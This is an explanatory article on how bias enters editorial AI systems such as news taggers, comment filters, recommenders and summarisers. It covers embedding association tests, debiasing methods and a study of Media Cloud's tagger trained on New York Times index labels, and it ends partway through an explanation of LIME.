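# Racial, gender and political bias in AI systems that sort, recommend and write news

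## What editorial AI systems do and what bias in them means

News organisations and online platforms use editorial AI systems, software that does part of an editor's work on news: labelling articles, choosing photographs, moderating comments, and ranking, summarising or writing stories. Most of these systems learn from examples, called training data, such as archived articles, labels that people attached to them, or records of readers' clicks. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), reports that over 62% of news organisations personalise content and that about 85% of newsrooms have at least experimented with generative AI.

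Critics accuse these systems of racial, gender and political bias, but "bias" can refer to several different faults. Telling them apart requires knowing each system's inputs, outputs and training data. In an invented example, a reporter files a 600-word story about a town council's vote to close a public swimming pool, a protest outside the town hall and two arrests.

### One story through five systems

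BBC journalists tag every article they publish with its main topics, and those tags affect where the article may appear. *Semantic Tagging and Text Classification for Archives and Content Production Systems* (Newell, 2021) describes Starfruit, the BBC software that suggests tags based on an article's text. BBC engineers trained it on five years of articles that journalists had tagged by hand, covering about 11,000 different tags, and retrained it every 48 hours.

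Starfruit is a classifier, a model that assigns one or more labels to an item, usually by giving each label a score. The software first turns the article into numbers. A word counts for more the more often it occurs in the article, and for less the more articles in the whole collection contain it, so "the" counts for almost nothing and "lifeguard" for a good deal. Training then compares the articles that carry a tag with those that do not, and settles on a weight for each word. In the simplest version the score for a tag is

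score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is the count for one word, each w is that word's weight, and b is a constant. If the total passes a threshold, the score above which the system applies a label, the tag goes on the list. "Arrested" will earn a large weight for a "Crime" tag. So will any other word that often turned up in crime stories, the name of a district for instance, because the arithmetic has no means of separating words that describe a crime from words that merely kept them company.

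Software that proposes a picture for a story uses a technique related to the word embedding. A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A training program uses a large body of text to adjust each word's numbers until they help to predict the words nearby, so "pool" and "lido" end up close together. One can treat each list as an arrow and measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Newell showed how an earlier BBC tagger, Mango, compared documents with candidate subjects in this way. "Birmingham" in a text could mean the English city, its football club, the city in Alabama or a horse, and the numbers for the surrounding document help to pick one.

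Newer models do the same across media. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures, places text and images in one shared space, and the system in *XL-HeadTags* (2024) uses a multilingual version of it to find the sentences in an article that best fit its pictures. *VLURes* (2025), a test set for models that handle both images and text, instead used similarity scores to choose a picture that fit the article's sentences. It discarded every image whose cosine similarity fell below 0.15 for all sentences in the article, then kept the one with the highest score. Under such a rule, one sentence about arrests can lead to a picture of a police van being chosen for a story mostly about a swimming pool. Commercial tools may also use editors' past choices as training data. Getty's recommender adjusts to the images an editor has picked before, according to Journalism UK's *Getty Images launches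 a new AI tool that helps publishers find* pictures.

Publishers also use AI to moderate readers' comments. The New York Times and Vox Media added Perspective, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, to their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day. Perspective learned from comments labelled by human raters. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. The publisher chooses the score at which comments are held for moderators. With a threshold of 0.9, moderators see few comments and miss many insults. Lowering it to 0.5 catches more insults but also holds up more harmless remarks.

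The score is easy to misread as a probability. Jigsaw scaled it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in an ordinary comment section. Even if four out of five comments scoring 0.8 in that collection were toxic, only about 17% of comments with the same score would be toxic on a site where one comment in twenty is toxic. Publishers will soon need a replacement because the service will end on December 31, 2026, according to a notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* website.

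A recommender ranks stories for each reader, usually from past clicks, and so determines where the pool story appears on that reader's page. It takes in the reader's history and a set of candidate stories, often with their tags, and returns an ordered list. Its training data are records of which stories readers saw and which they opened. A common method, collaborative filtering, looks for readers with similar histories. If those readers opened the pool story, the system moves it up the given reader's list. No editor has marked any of the training examples as good or bad. A missing click is ambiguous, because the reader may have disliked the headline or never scrolled that far. Readers can also click only on stories that an earlier ranking showed them, so the system partly learns from its own past output.

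Some readers will read a language model's summary instead of opening the article. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise, classify and choose between texts. It first learns by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and its developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To summarise an article, it takes the article and an instruction as input and generates new text piece by piece. A classifier can only return labels from its list, an embedding is only numbers, and a recommender only puts existing stories in order, but a language model's output is not limited to a fixed set, so it is harder to list in advance what it might add or drop. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of three AI-powered web browsers, examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles and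 found support in the source article for roughly 83% of the sentences.

Language models are also taking over the earlier steps. *How dmg media is building an AI ‘foundational layer’ for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026) describes Mail iQ, a set of tools at the Daily Mail's publisher that suggests tags, search headlines and social media posts. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) uses a GPT model instead of human labellers to assign topics to news articles, then trains a smaller classifier on those labels. The researchers used real articles rather than machine-written ones to limit the bias they might import from the GPT model, but the classifier will still learn any tendencies in that model's labelling.

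For now, the AI tools in a newsroom mostly work separately. Kunova (2026), in *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?*, reports that journalists combine the tools' outputs by hand, and that the news agencies AP and Reuters want a common standard to connect the tools from newsgathering to publication. That would save labour, but it would also let a wrong tag pass through more stages before anyone looked at it.

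### Three things called bias

A stereotyped association is a learned link between a group and a topic or trait that changes the system's output when only the group changes. An error disparity is a difference between groups in how often a system makes a given kind of mistake. Skewed exposure occurs when a group, outlet or viewpoint receives a share of attention or display positions that differs from the distribution chosen as a baseline. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

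Suppose the town with the swimming pool has two ethnic groups, here called Ardens and Brells, and the local paper uses a tagger with a "Crime" tag. Two versions of a story about a school concert are identical except for the family's name. The version with a Brell name scores 0.20 for "Crime" and the version with an Arden name scores 0.30. This difference is a stereotyped association. If the threshold is 0.5, and under either name every crime story scores above it and every other story below it, the tagger makes no mistakes, so counting errors would not reveal the association. It would show up only in a paired-input test, which runs the system twice on texts that are identical except for the name.

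Now the paper lowers the threshold to 0.25 to avoid missing crime stories. The concert gets a "Crime" tag if the family is Arden and none if it is Brell. Suppose the paper runs 1,000 stories about each group, of which 100 really concern crime, and the tagger finds all of those. It also wrongly tags 90 of the other 900 Arden stories and 18 of the 900 Brell stories. The false alarm rate is therefore 10% for Ardens and 2% for Brells, which is an error disparity. If the tag fills a crime page automatically, that page will hold 190 Arden stories and 118 Brell stories, so Ardens take up 62% of it, where correct tagging would have given them half. If the newsroom uses the tag only to count its own output, readers see no difference, so exposure does not change.

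Errors can also affect one group more than others without any stereotype about that group. Suppose fans of the Arden district's football club call their team the Bandits, so the tagger labels its match reports "Crime". Replacing "Arden" with "Brell" in those reports would not change the score, but stories about Ardens would still get more wrong tags.

Exposure can be skewed even when the tagger makes no errors. If the paper's only court reporter works in the courthouse nearest the Arden district, seven in ten of its crime stories may concern Ardens. The crime page will then be 70% Arden, even though every tag is correct and swapping names in the stories doesn't change the tags. Whether 70% is too much depends on the baseline, which could be the Arden share of the town's population, of its court records or of the stories the paper had available.

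### Where a bias comes from

After finding a bias, one still has to work out who or what must change. In *It's a feature, not a bug*, a survey of newsroom practice for the Reuters Institute, Sharma writes that bias can enter during data collection, model design or deployment. Sharma also describes a scheme from a technical workshop that divides biases into statistical biases, such as groups missing from a sample; cognitive biases, which come from people's habits of judgement; and social biases, which carry older inequalities into the data. These categories overlap a good deal, so for an editorial system it is more useful to ask whether the bias comes from the training data, the design, the editors or the readers.

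Training data are a well-known source of bias. Starfruit reproduces the tagging habits of the journalists it learned from. If they had applied the "Crime" tag too readily to stories about one group, the classifier would do the same, and more closely the better it learned. Checking its tags against the journalists' own would show high accuracy despite the bias. Training data can also be skewed in other ways, such as in which groups they include or which decade they come from.

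Design choices can produce bias even when the data is not itself biased. The BBC built up a vocabulary of 70,000 tags, but its engineers trained Starfruit only on those that journalists had used at least ten times. The threshold was sensible because a classifier learns little from three examples, but it means the software will never suggest the tag for a rarely covered community or a very small party. How raters are told to label comments is also a design choice. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective required a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while the instructions to raters required only one of the two.

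A tagger does not have to learn from data. Parrucci, who worked on the New York Times system, explains in *Tagging tool at The New York Times* that staff there write rules by hand. A rule may depend on how often a phrase occurs or whether it appears in the headline. To distinguish two men called John Adams, the software looks for words like "opera" for the composer and "federalist" for the president. Parrucci values the rules because people can see why one matched, and because they cover new topics that have no examples yet. But a rule writer who listed a district's name among the signs of crime would create the Arden problem without any training data.

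Bias may also come from the editor. At the Times, newsroom staff select every tag before it is added to an article, and staff at the Daily Mail's publisher must approve what Mail iQ proposes, so a slanted tag on a published article may be a person's choice from a fair list. Other systems work without an editor. The trade magazine InPublishing reports that News UK, publisher of The Times of London, relies on an outside service to sort articles for advertisers with no human check, and that the service sometimes sorts them wrongly. *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and describes a design in which software groups incoming reports into running stories and updates the editorial output itself.

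Editors also influence what happens before there is an article to tag. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region and found that journalists set up general AI tools with their own prompts and materials. Those set-ups affect which sources a journalist comes across, and the finished text does not show which sources the tool never returned. The interviewees mostly saw such gaps as technical faults that a better prompt or model would fix. Because the study had only 16 participants, some of them recruited through the researchers' own networks, it can show that set-ups have this effect but not how often it matters.

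Readers influence a personalised feed through their clicks. During the 2022 Danish elections, the tabloid Ekstra Bladet ran a controlled test of its personalised feed. According to Sharma, the personalised version leaned further to the right, carried less hard news and covered a narrower range of subjects. Each difference was small but statistically significant. The comparison links the shift to personalisation, but it does not separate the effect of what readers wanted from the effect of how the ranking formula turned their clicks into a list.

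Hartmann and colleagues write that outside researchers have measured disparities in Perspective's scores for years but have been unable to explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or how they worked.

### Why political leaning is a different case

Most editors would agree that changing a family's name from Arden to Brell should not change a story's tags, and that a comment filter should not make more mistakes with women than with men. Part of this applies to politics too. If two readers write the same insult, one about a left-wing councillor and the other about a right-wing one, the filter should give both comments the same score, and anyone can test whether it does.

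The comparison fails for exposure, because there is no agreed figure for how much of the news each viewpoint should get. Even Britain, which regulates political balance in broadcasting, does not set one. *Section five* of the broadcasting code from Ofcom, the UK regulator, requires news to show "due impartiality", where "due" means "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters need not divide time equally between views or represent every argument. On major controversies they must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give them due weight, which leaves editors to judge which views are significant and how much weight they are due.

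The political bias measured in a news feed depends on the baseline. Suppose a feed shows a reader 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning stories. It tilts left compared with an even split. If 70% of the stories available that day were left-leaning, the recommender has moved the mix to the right, and if the local vote was 60% left and 40% right, the feed matches it exactly. Disputes over how often women or ethnic minorities should appear in the news are largely about which population to count. But counting supporters does not settle how much space a viewpoint should get, since an editor may have good reason to give a popular claim less space when the evidence is against it.

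Even a reduction in slant is open to dispute. The audit of AI browsers found that their summaries were substantially less partisan than the source articles, and also less angry and fearful. That is probably an improvement when the source is a news report on the council's vote, but removing the slant from an opinion column attacking the closure would leave out most of what the columnist had to say.

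## How news archives are skewed and how the skew is measured

A training dataset is skewed if its mix of groups, viewpoints, labels or periods differs from what the system's task requires. An accurate archive can therefore still be skewed. If women make up 15% of the people in a newspaper's sports stories, the archive may accurately reflect what the sports desk covered, but it offers few examples for training software to recognise women footballers.

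### Four kinds of skew

Representation skew means that some groups appear too rarely, or only in certain roles. The 15% above is a real figure for sports coverage in newspapers, television and radio. It comes from *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025), the latest report of the Global Media Monitoring Project. Every five years, the project's volunteers around the world count the people in one day's news.

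Label skew comes from the labels annotators gave each item. Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, studied a tagger trained on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, whose decades-old subject labels include an outdated term for Black people. Adding more articles about Black people would not fix this if the new articles carried the same label.

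Association skew means that certain words or topics repeatedly appear alongside one group. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias in New York Times*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) used software to sort New York Times and Fox News articles by topic and by the racial group they discussed. Middle Eastern people or groups were the subject of 93.6% of the terrorism articles in the Times and 95.4% of those on Fox.

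Time skew arises when an archive covers a period unlike the one in which the system will be used. Ibrahim and colleagues found that news coverage linked Asians with disease only briefly, during the Covid-19 pandemic. A tagger trained only on articles from 2020 would keep applying that link to later articles.

Click records can also be skewed, as can the web text used to train language models, in which some political viewpoints are more common than others.

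### Who appears in the news

On May 6, 2025, the monitoring project's volunteers in 94 countries coded 30,049 news items featuring 58,563 people. Women were 29% of the people on news websites and 26% of those in newspapers, television and radio, up from 17% in 1995. Most of that rise came before 2010.

| Women's share of people in newspaper, television and radio news | 1995 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
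| All topics | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Politics and government | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Economy | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Science and health | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| Social and legal | 19% | 30% | 27% |

Representation skew and time skew compound each other. A tagger trained on thirty years of political stories would have a smaller share of women in its training data than one trained on last year's, even though the older stories don't show who holds office now.

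Women and men also appeared in different roles. In the older media, women were 45% of the people quoted for popular opinion and 73% of those described only as a homemaker or parent, but 23% of the experts. On news websites, they were 28% of the experts. Women from ethnic, racial and religious minorities were about 2% of the people featured in the older media and 4% of those featured online. For men from these minorities, the shares were about 3% and 5%.

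How much of this is bias depends on whether the baseline is women's share of the population, which is about half, or their smaller share of the posts that political and business reporters cover. Macharia and colleagues estimate that real-world inequality does not explain 65% to 75% of the gender inequality in news. They attribute that portion to a mixture of other factors, not to editors' prejudice alone. A more direct sign of newsroom influence is that women reporters have consistently featured a higher share of female sources than their male colleagues, by five or six percentage points in the older media and nine online. Part of that difference may come from who gets sent to which story.

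The most detailed figures on race in this area cover only two outlets. Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 123,000 pictures of people from the arts, sport, food and travel pages of the Times and Fox News between 2012 and 2022. White people were a large majority in every section. Black people appeared in 33% of the sports pictures on Fox and 25% of those in the Times. Both figures are well above the Black share of the American population, but not obviously above the Black share of athletes in the leagues that American sports pages follow most. Outside sport, the Times usually showed minorities more often than Fox did. Men appeared in 89% of Fox's sports pictures and 81.5% of those in the Times.

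The text analysis covered 441,321 articles, including political, national and world news. In articles with a Black victim and an identifiable perpetrator, the perpetrator was White in 92% of cases in the Times and 76% on Fox. When the victim was White, the perpetrator in Fox's articles was Middle Eastern half the time. Most American homicides involve a victim and a killer of the same race, so these figures mainly reflect which events national outlets write about, such as the murder of George Floyd, the Charleston church shooting or a terrorist attack. Software trained on either archive would learn an unrepresentative picture of violence, and that picture would differ between the two.

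These measurements contain errors. The face classifier identified the correct racial group, out of seven, in 75% of test pictures, and did much worse on Latino faces than on Black ones. Human coders agreed with the software's racial label for about 73% of the articles they checked. The 95% figure for terrorism has a further problem, because a language model labelled the racial group that each article discussed. If that model had already learned to link terrorism with the Middle East, it could have chosen "Middle Eastern" partly because the article was about terrorism. The true share is probably still high, but this possible bias and the labeller's error rate make the exact figure somewhat uncertain.

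### The word embedding association test

Counting how often a group appears reveals little about the language around it. To study that language, researchers often train a word embedding on the archive and measure which words end up close together. The usual measure is the word embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair, for example, Black or White faces with pleasant and unpleasant words.

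Its basic ingredient is the cosine similarity between two words' lists of numbers:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine is 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have a few hundred numbers per word.

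Suppose a researcher trains a word embedding on the local paper from the invented town of Ardens and Brells. The researcher picks typical names from each group, along with lists of pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant words such as "filth". For each name, the researcher averages its cosine similarities with the pleasant words and subtracts the average for the unpleasant words.

| Name | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | Difference |
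|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin (Arden) | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Tamsa (Arden) | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Wickel (Brell) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pello (Brell) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The Brell names average 0.06 and the Arden names −0.06, a gap of 0.12. The test calculates an effect size by dividing this gap by the standard deviation of all the differences, which measures how spread out they are. The standard deviation here is about 0.083, so the effect size is about 1.4. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

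To check whether chance could have produced the gap, the researcher then shuffles the names into two random groups many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four names can be split only six ways, so even the most extreme result would turn up one time in six. The standard race tests use 16 or 32 names in each group.

The score measures only the difference between the two groups. If both groups' names were close to pleasant words, but Brell names were closer, the effect size could be as large as in a newspaper that was openly hostile to Ardens.

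### What researchers found in news text

The embedding that researchers have examined most is one Google released after training its word2vec program on about 100 billion words of Google News text. It represents each word as 300 numbers. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the numbers for "he" from those for "she" and searched for other pairs of words that differed in the same direction. Some pairs were harmless, like "queen" and "king". Others matched "nurse" with "surgeon" and "sewing" with "carpentry". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 pairs to be gender stereotypes.

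The same embedding scores very high on the gender version of the association test, which compares male and female names with words about careers and families. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an effect size of 1.89. On racial bias, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that the nearest word to "black male" in Bolukbasi's Google News embedding was "assaulted", while the nearest two-word phrase to "white male" was "entitled to". A single nearest neighbour is weak evidence, however, because a modest change in the training text can produce a different one.

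Garg and colleagues applied the method across time in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018). To cover most of the twentieth century, they used embeddings trained decade by decade on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, which holds about 400 million words. For 1988 to 2005, they trained their own on New York Times articles. When women's share of an occupation changed in the census, the occupation's association with women in print tended to change too. In the Times embeddings, words about terrorism moved closer to words about Islam after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders* describes separate embeddings for each three-year block of Kenya's Daily Nation from 1998 to 2019. Splitting an archive by period guards against time skew,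 but each embedding is then trained on less text.

In South Africa, *The news in black and white* (2025) used word2vec embeddings trained on articles about Covid-19 vaccination from 76 news sources. The study found a consistent racial bias in the language about social and economic conditions. Its results for health were weaker and mixed, probably because of the choice of articles, according to the paper. This is plausible because vaccination stories are not typical of health coverage.

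A later study, *Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, replicated the economic result with 27,140 vaccination articles and examined which outlets were responsible. It trained ten embeddings, each on a different sample of 3,900 articles from 39 outlets, and represented each outlet, like each word, as a list of numbers. Business and finance outlets were closest to stereotypes of White people, while metropolitan and community newspapers and government media were closest to stereotypes of Black people. But all the outlets had meaningful associations with both, so dropping a few titles from a training set would not remove the pattern. A business paper may also be close to words about White wealth because its reporters stereotype people or simply because they write about the people who own most of the companies, and this measure cannot distinguish the two.

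### Does an association show prejudice?

One objection to calling these results bias is that the embedding is working as intended. If most of the nurses in the news are women, "nurse" should end up closer to "woman" than to "man", even if nobody wrote a prejudiced sentence. Garg and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since women's actual share of different occupations accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly the Google News embedding associated those occupations with women.

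That leaves the other half unexplained, and a correlation with the census cannot show that the size of each association is right. Coverage also differs from the world it describes, as the figures on women experts suggest. And an association can be true of the archive but wrong for the task. A tagger shouldn't give a school concert a higher "Crime" score because people with the same surname have appeared in court, even if many have. The objection is a better argument against treating an association score as evidence about journalists' attitudes than against worrying about what a classifier will do with it.

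There is also evidence that the test sometimes measures coverage inaccurately. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion geotagged tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a general embedding on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They ran the association test with Black and White names and compared each area's score with local measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

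The test gave mixed results. Areas where Black names were closer to unpleasant words also showed more implicit bias in online psychological tests. The correlation was 0.23, and the relationship held up after the researchers controlled for poverty, education and population. But with other measures the relationship was reversed: areas with more racial resentment in surveys had lower anti-Black scores.

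The explanation was how often the names occurred. Embeddings tend to place rare words near each other, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones because people use more positive language overall. A rare name can therefore end up near "filth" even if no one used the two together. Black names were rarer in tweets from places where fewer Black people lived, so those places got higher anti-Black scores. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the relative frequency of Black names, the link with implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five relationships remained statistically significant.

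News archives are open to the same error as tweets when minorities are a small fraction of the people featured. The test would then report representation skew as hostile language. The risk is greater when someone compares two outlets or two decades, because the frequency of the names may differ between them. Researchers have also used the test to assess the political leanings of websites, where the names of politicians or parties could cause the same problem.

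Another doubt is that cosines are a good guide to meaning only if the words' arrows spread out fairly evenly in all directions. In some embeddings the arrows crowd together, so almost any two words look similar. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average cosine between random items was 0.997. Ono and colleagues corrected for this by centring the arrows on zero, shrinking the directions with the most spread and stretching those with the least. They then reran ten standard association tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

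Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were about race. On the longest list of names, the racial effect in an embedding trained on Wikipedia and newswire text fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant. The effect in the Google News embedding also lost significance on that list, but on two shorter lists it shrank and remained significant. In the Google News embedding, the link between men and careers fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.81, but two other gender results, which linked men with mathematics and science rather than the arts, were no longer significant.

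The corrected figures are not necessarily the true ones. The Google News word vectors were already well spread before the correction, with an average cosine of 0.059. After it, the embedding agreed slightly less well with human judgements of similarity on two of three benchmarks and slightly better on the third. The improvement was large for GPT-2, whose uncorrected scores were close to meaningless. For Google News, the safer reading is that the career result is solid and the race results depend on how they are measured.

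Measurements of racial bias in embeddings depend on which names researchers choose. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared ways of building a race scale in an embedding and found that lists of African and European names gave more stable results than other categories. American names, which the original association test used, carried over less well to other settings.

### Whiteness as the unmarked norm

Both the association test and simple race scales treat Black and White as symmetric opposites, an assumption that sociologists of race have long questioned. Newspapers often mention that someone is Black where they would not mention that someone is White, so whiteness is the unstated default. If the same is true of word embeddings, ordinary words unrelated to race will lie closer to the White end of the scale.

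*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested this with 180 everyday words that raters had scored as racially neutral, such as words for tools and places. For each of three embeddings, the researchers averaged the numbers representing a set of African names, then did the same for a set of European names. They used the line between the two averages as the race scale and recorded where each neutral word fell on it.

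In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, general web text and some news, at least 99% of the neutral words fell on the European side. The skew was much weaker in the two news embeddings, Google News and a South African one trained on 1.3 million articles. The researchers had expected the news archives to be more skewed than the general collection.

Word frequency again explains part of the result. When the researchers swapped in 189 rarer neutral words, the tilt persisted in the Wikipedia-based embedding, nearly disappeared in the South African one and moved slightly towards the African side in Google News. The evidence for a White default is therefore good for the Wikipedia-based embedding but shaky for news. The African names also complicate the finding, because they came from South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Kenya and may stand apart in American text as much for being foreign as for being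 Black. The raters often disagreed about which words were neutral, though the researchers kept only words with a low average score for racial association.

A set of neutral words is a useful control for interpreting ordinary association scores and takes little work to add. If the word "table" is as skewed towards European names as a pleasant word is, the pleasant word's score is no evidence of how newspapers judge the two groups.

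### Removing the gender direction

If a bias lies along a direction in the embedding, it seems natural to delete that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and found the main direction the differences had in common. They then removed it from every word that ought to be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

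Here w is the word's list of numbers, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g is how far the word lies in that direction. If the axes were rotated to make gender the first of the 300 numbers, this step would set that number to zero and leave the other 299 unchanged. Words like "grandmother" keep their gender, so someone has to choose which words to exempt. A last step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to each neutral word. Afterwards, crowd workers found stereotypes in 6% of the top 150 pairs, down from 19%.

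Race and religion need a different version of the method because they have more than two groups. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini et al., 2019) extended the method to several groups at once and reported that the altered embeddings still performed well on standard language tasks.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the gender version leaves much of the bias in place. "Nurse" may no longer lean towards "she", but it is still near "receptionist" and "hairdresser", because those words also resemble one another in the other 299 numbers. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original Google News embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards women. They used a standard program to sort the debiased versions into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original male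 and female lists with 92.5% accuracy.

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the debiased words and used it to predict the original gender lean of another 4,000. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 98% before debiasing. A news tagger built on the debiased embedding could still use these leftover patterns to treat stories with many stereotypically female words differently from those with many stereotypically male ones.

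## A news tagger that learned an outdated racial label

Media Cloud is a free archive of online news, started at Harvard in 2007, that researchers use to study what the media cover. Its software labeled English-language stories by theme, such as "elections" or "education and schools", until its operators switched off the original system in December 2023. One label was "blacks". Bhargava and colleagues, some of whom help run the archive, noticed this label while using the tagger in their own research and investigated what kind of story received it.

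*Media Cloud* (Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues, 2021) describes how the archive labelled stories. The Google News word embedding turned a story's words into numbers, and a classifier trained on the New York Times Annotated Corpus used them to score the story for each label. The paper credits the method to *News Matter* (Rubinovitz, 2017), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for which Rubinovitz also built a prototype for readers to filter and organise their own news. By 2021 the archive was taking in roughly a million stories a day, so even a rare kind of mistake would have produced many wrong labels.

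### Twenty years of index terms

The corpus contains over 1.8 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1, 1987 and June 19, 2007. According to *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (Sandhaus, 2008), library scientists tagged more than 1.5 million of them by hand, choosing from a fixed vocabulary of people, places, organisations and topics. Software tagged over 275,000 articles, and the website's production staff checked the results. The labels therefore come from professional indexers following house rules, and "blacks" was one of their standard terms.

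Such a large collection of hand-labelled news was useful well beyond journalism research. Johns Hopkins University's *Concretely Annotated New York Times* added automatic grammatical analysis to all 1.8 million articles. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Case study #2*, a linguistics course used the corpus to show students how to tell sports stories from business stories by their words alone. The licence allowed only non-commercial work. The provider withdrew the corpus from distribution as of February 2024. This makes it harder for anyone new to check the labels, but software already trained on them still works.

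Researchers doubted the labels long before the Media Cloud study. Mozzherina (2013), in *An approach to improving the classification of the New York Times Annotated Corpus*, argued that indexers working over twenty years were bound to disagree and to need new tags. Rayl and Sinha (2022) had a similar concern about a subject unrelated to race. They relabelled 27 million Reuters articles as being about debt or not, because changing standards might have made the journalists' original labels inconsistent.

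The "blacks" label shows this inconsistency. It appears on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the corpus, and is the 52nd most common label. A second label, "blacks (in US)", appears on 9,317 articles. The two often occur together, and the difference between them is hard to see in an American newspaper that mostly covers Americans. The other labels that most often accompany "blacks" are "politics and government", "discrimination", "education and schools" and "elections".

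The word "blacks" in an article strongly predicted the label, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the two always went together. Bhargava and colleagues give this figure beside a chart of yearly use and don't make clear whether they calculated it across articles or across years. If across articles, the indexers applied the label to nearly the same articles that a simple search for the word would find. If across years, the figure shows only that the word and the label became rarer together. Either way, the label was falling out of use before the corpus ended.

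### Four sets of articles and one threshold

To see how the tagger used the label, the researchers ran it on four sets of articles. Two contained Times articles from its training data, and the other two contained articles it had not been trained on.

| Articles | Number | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Times articles with the "blacks" label, 1987–2007 | 5,000 | The most high scores |
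| Times articles without the label, 1987–2007 | 5,000 | Few high scores |
| Black American news outlets, April 2023 | 437 | The second most high scores |
| National American outlets, April 2023 | 8,163 | Scores much like those for the training data as a whole |

The threshold was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level the Media Cloud team had earlier found useful for displaying labels in its research tool. Only about one in eighty training articles had the label, so the classifier will tend to give it low scores, and a threshold of 0.5 could miss many of the stories it should catch.

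Surprisingly, among stories that passed the threshold, those from Black outlets scored lower than those in any other set, including the Times articles that indexers had not labelled "blacks". Bhargava and colleagues suggest that journalists at these outlets write differently from the Times reporters and Google News sources whose text was used to build the tagger.

The researchers acknowledge that part of the original expectation was naive. A Black newspaper also runs stories about tax deadlines and road closures, which should score low. That could explain why a story from the Black press might miss the threshold, but not why the stories that passed scored so low. A more likely reason is that a newspaper written for Black readers has less need to say that the people in a story are Black. The tagger learned from a general newspaper, which said so more often.

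If the Black outlets' tagged stories score closest to 0.2, raising the threshold will probably remove a larger share of them than of the national outlets' stories. A topic page on Black Americans that relied on this tag would then lose stories from Black newspapers first, even though the same threshold applied to every outlet.

### Finding the words behind a score

The researchers then used LIME to find which words raised the score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced this method in 2016 to explain a classifier's individual decisions. LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works even when nobody can interpret the calculations between them.

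Suppose a report on the town council's decision to close a pool quotes a protester who blames the decision on racism, and the tagger gives the report a score of 0.36 for the label "blacks". LIME removes words from the report and runs each altered version through the tagger. If LIME varied only two words, the scores might be as follows.

| Version of the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.36 |
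| Without "pool" | 0.38 |
| Without "racism" | 0.05 |
| Without either word | 0.07 |

LIME then fits a simple formula to the scores. Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing:

score ≈ 0.07 + 0.31 × "racism" − 0.02 × "pool"

The word "racism" adds 0.31, nearly the whole score, while "pool" subtracts a little. A real article has hundreds of words, so LIME removes random combinations of them and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. Bhargava and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each article. The resulting formula is local, meaning it describes how the tagger behaves on text similar to one article and may not hold for another.

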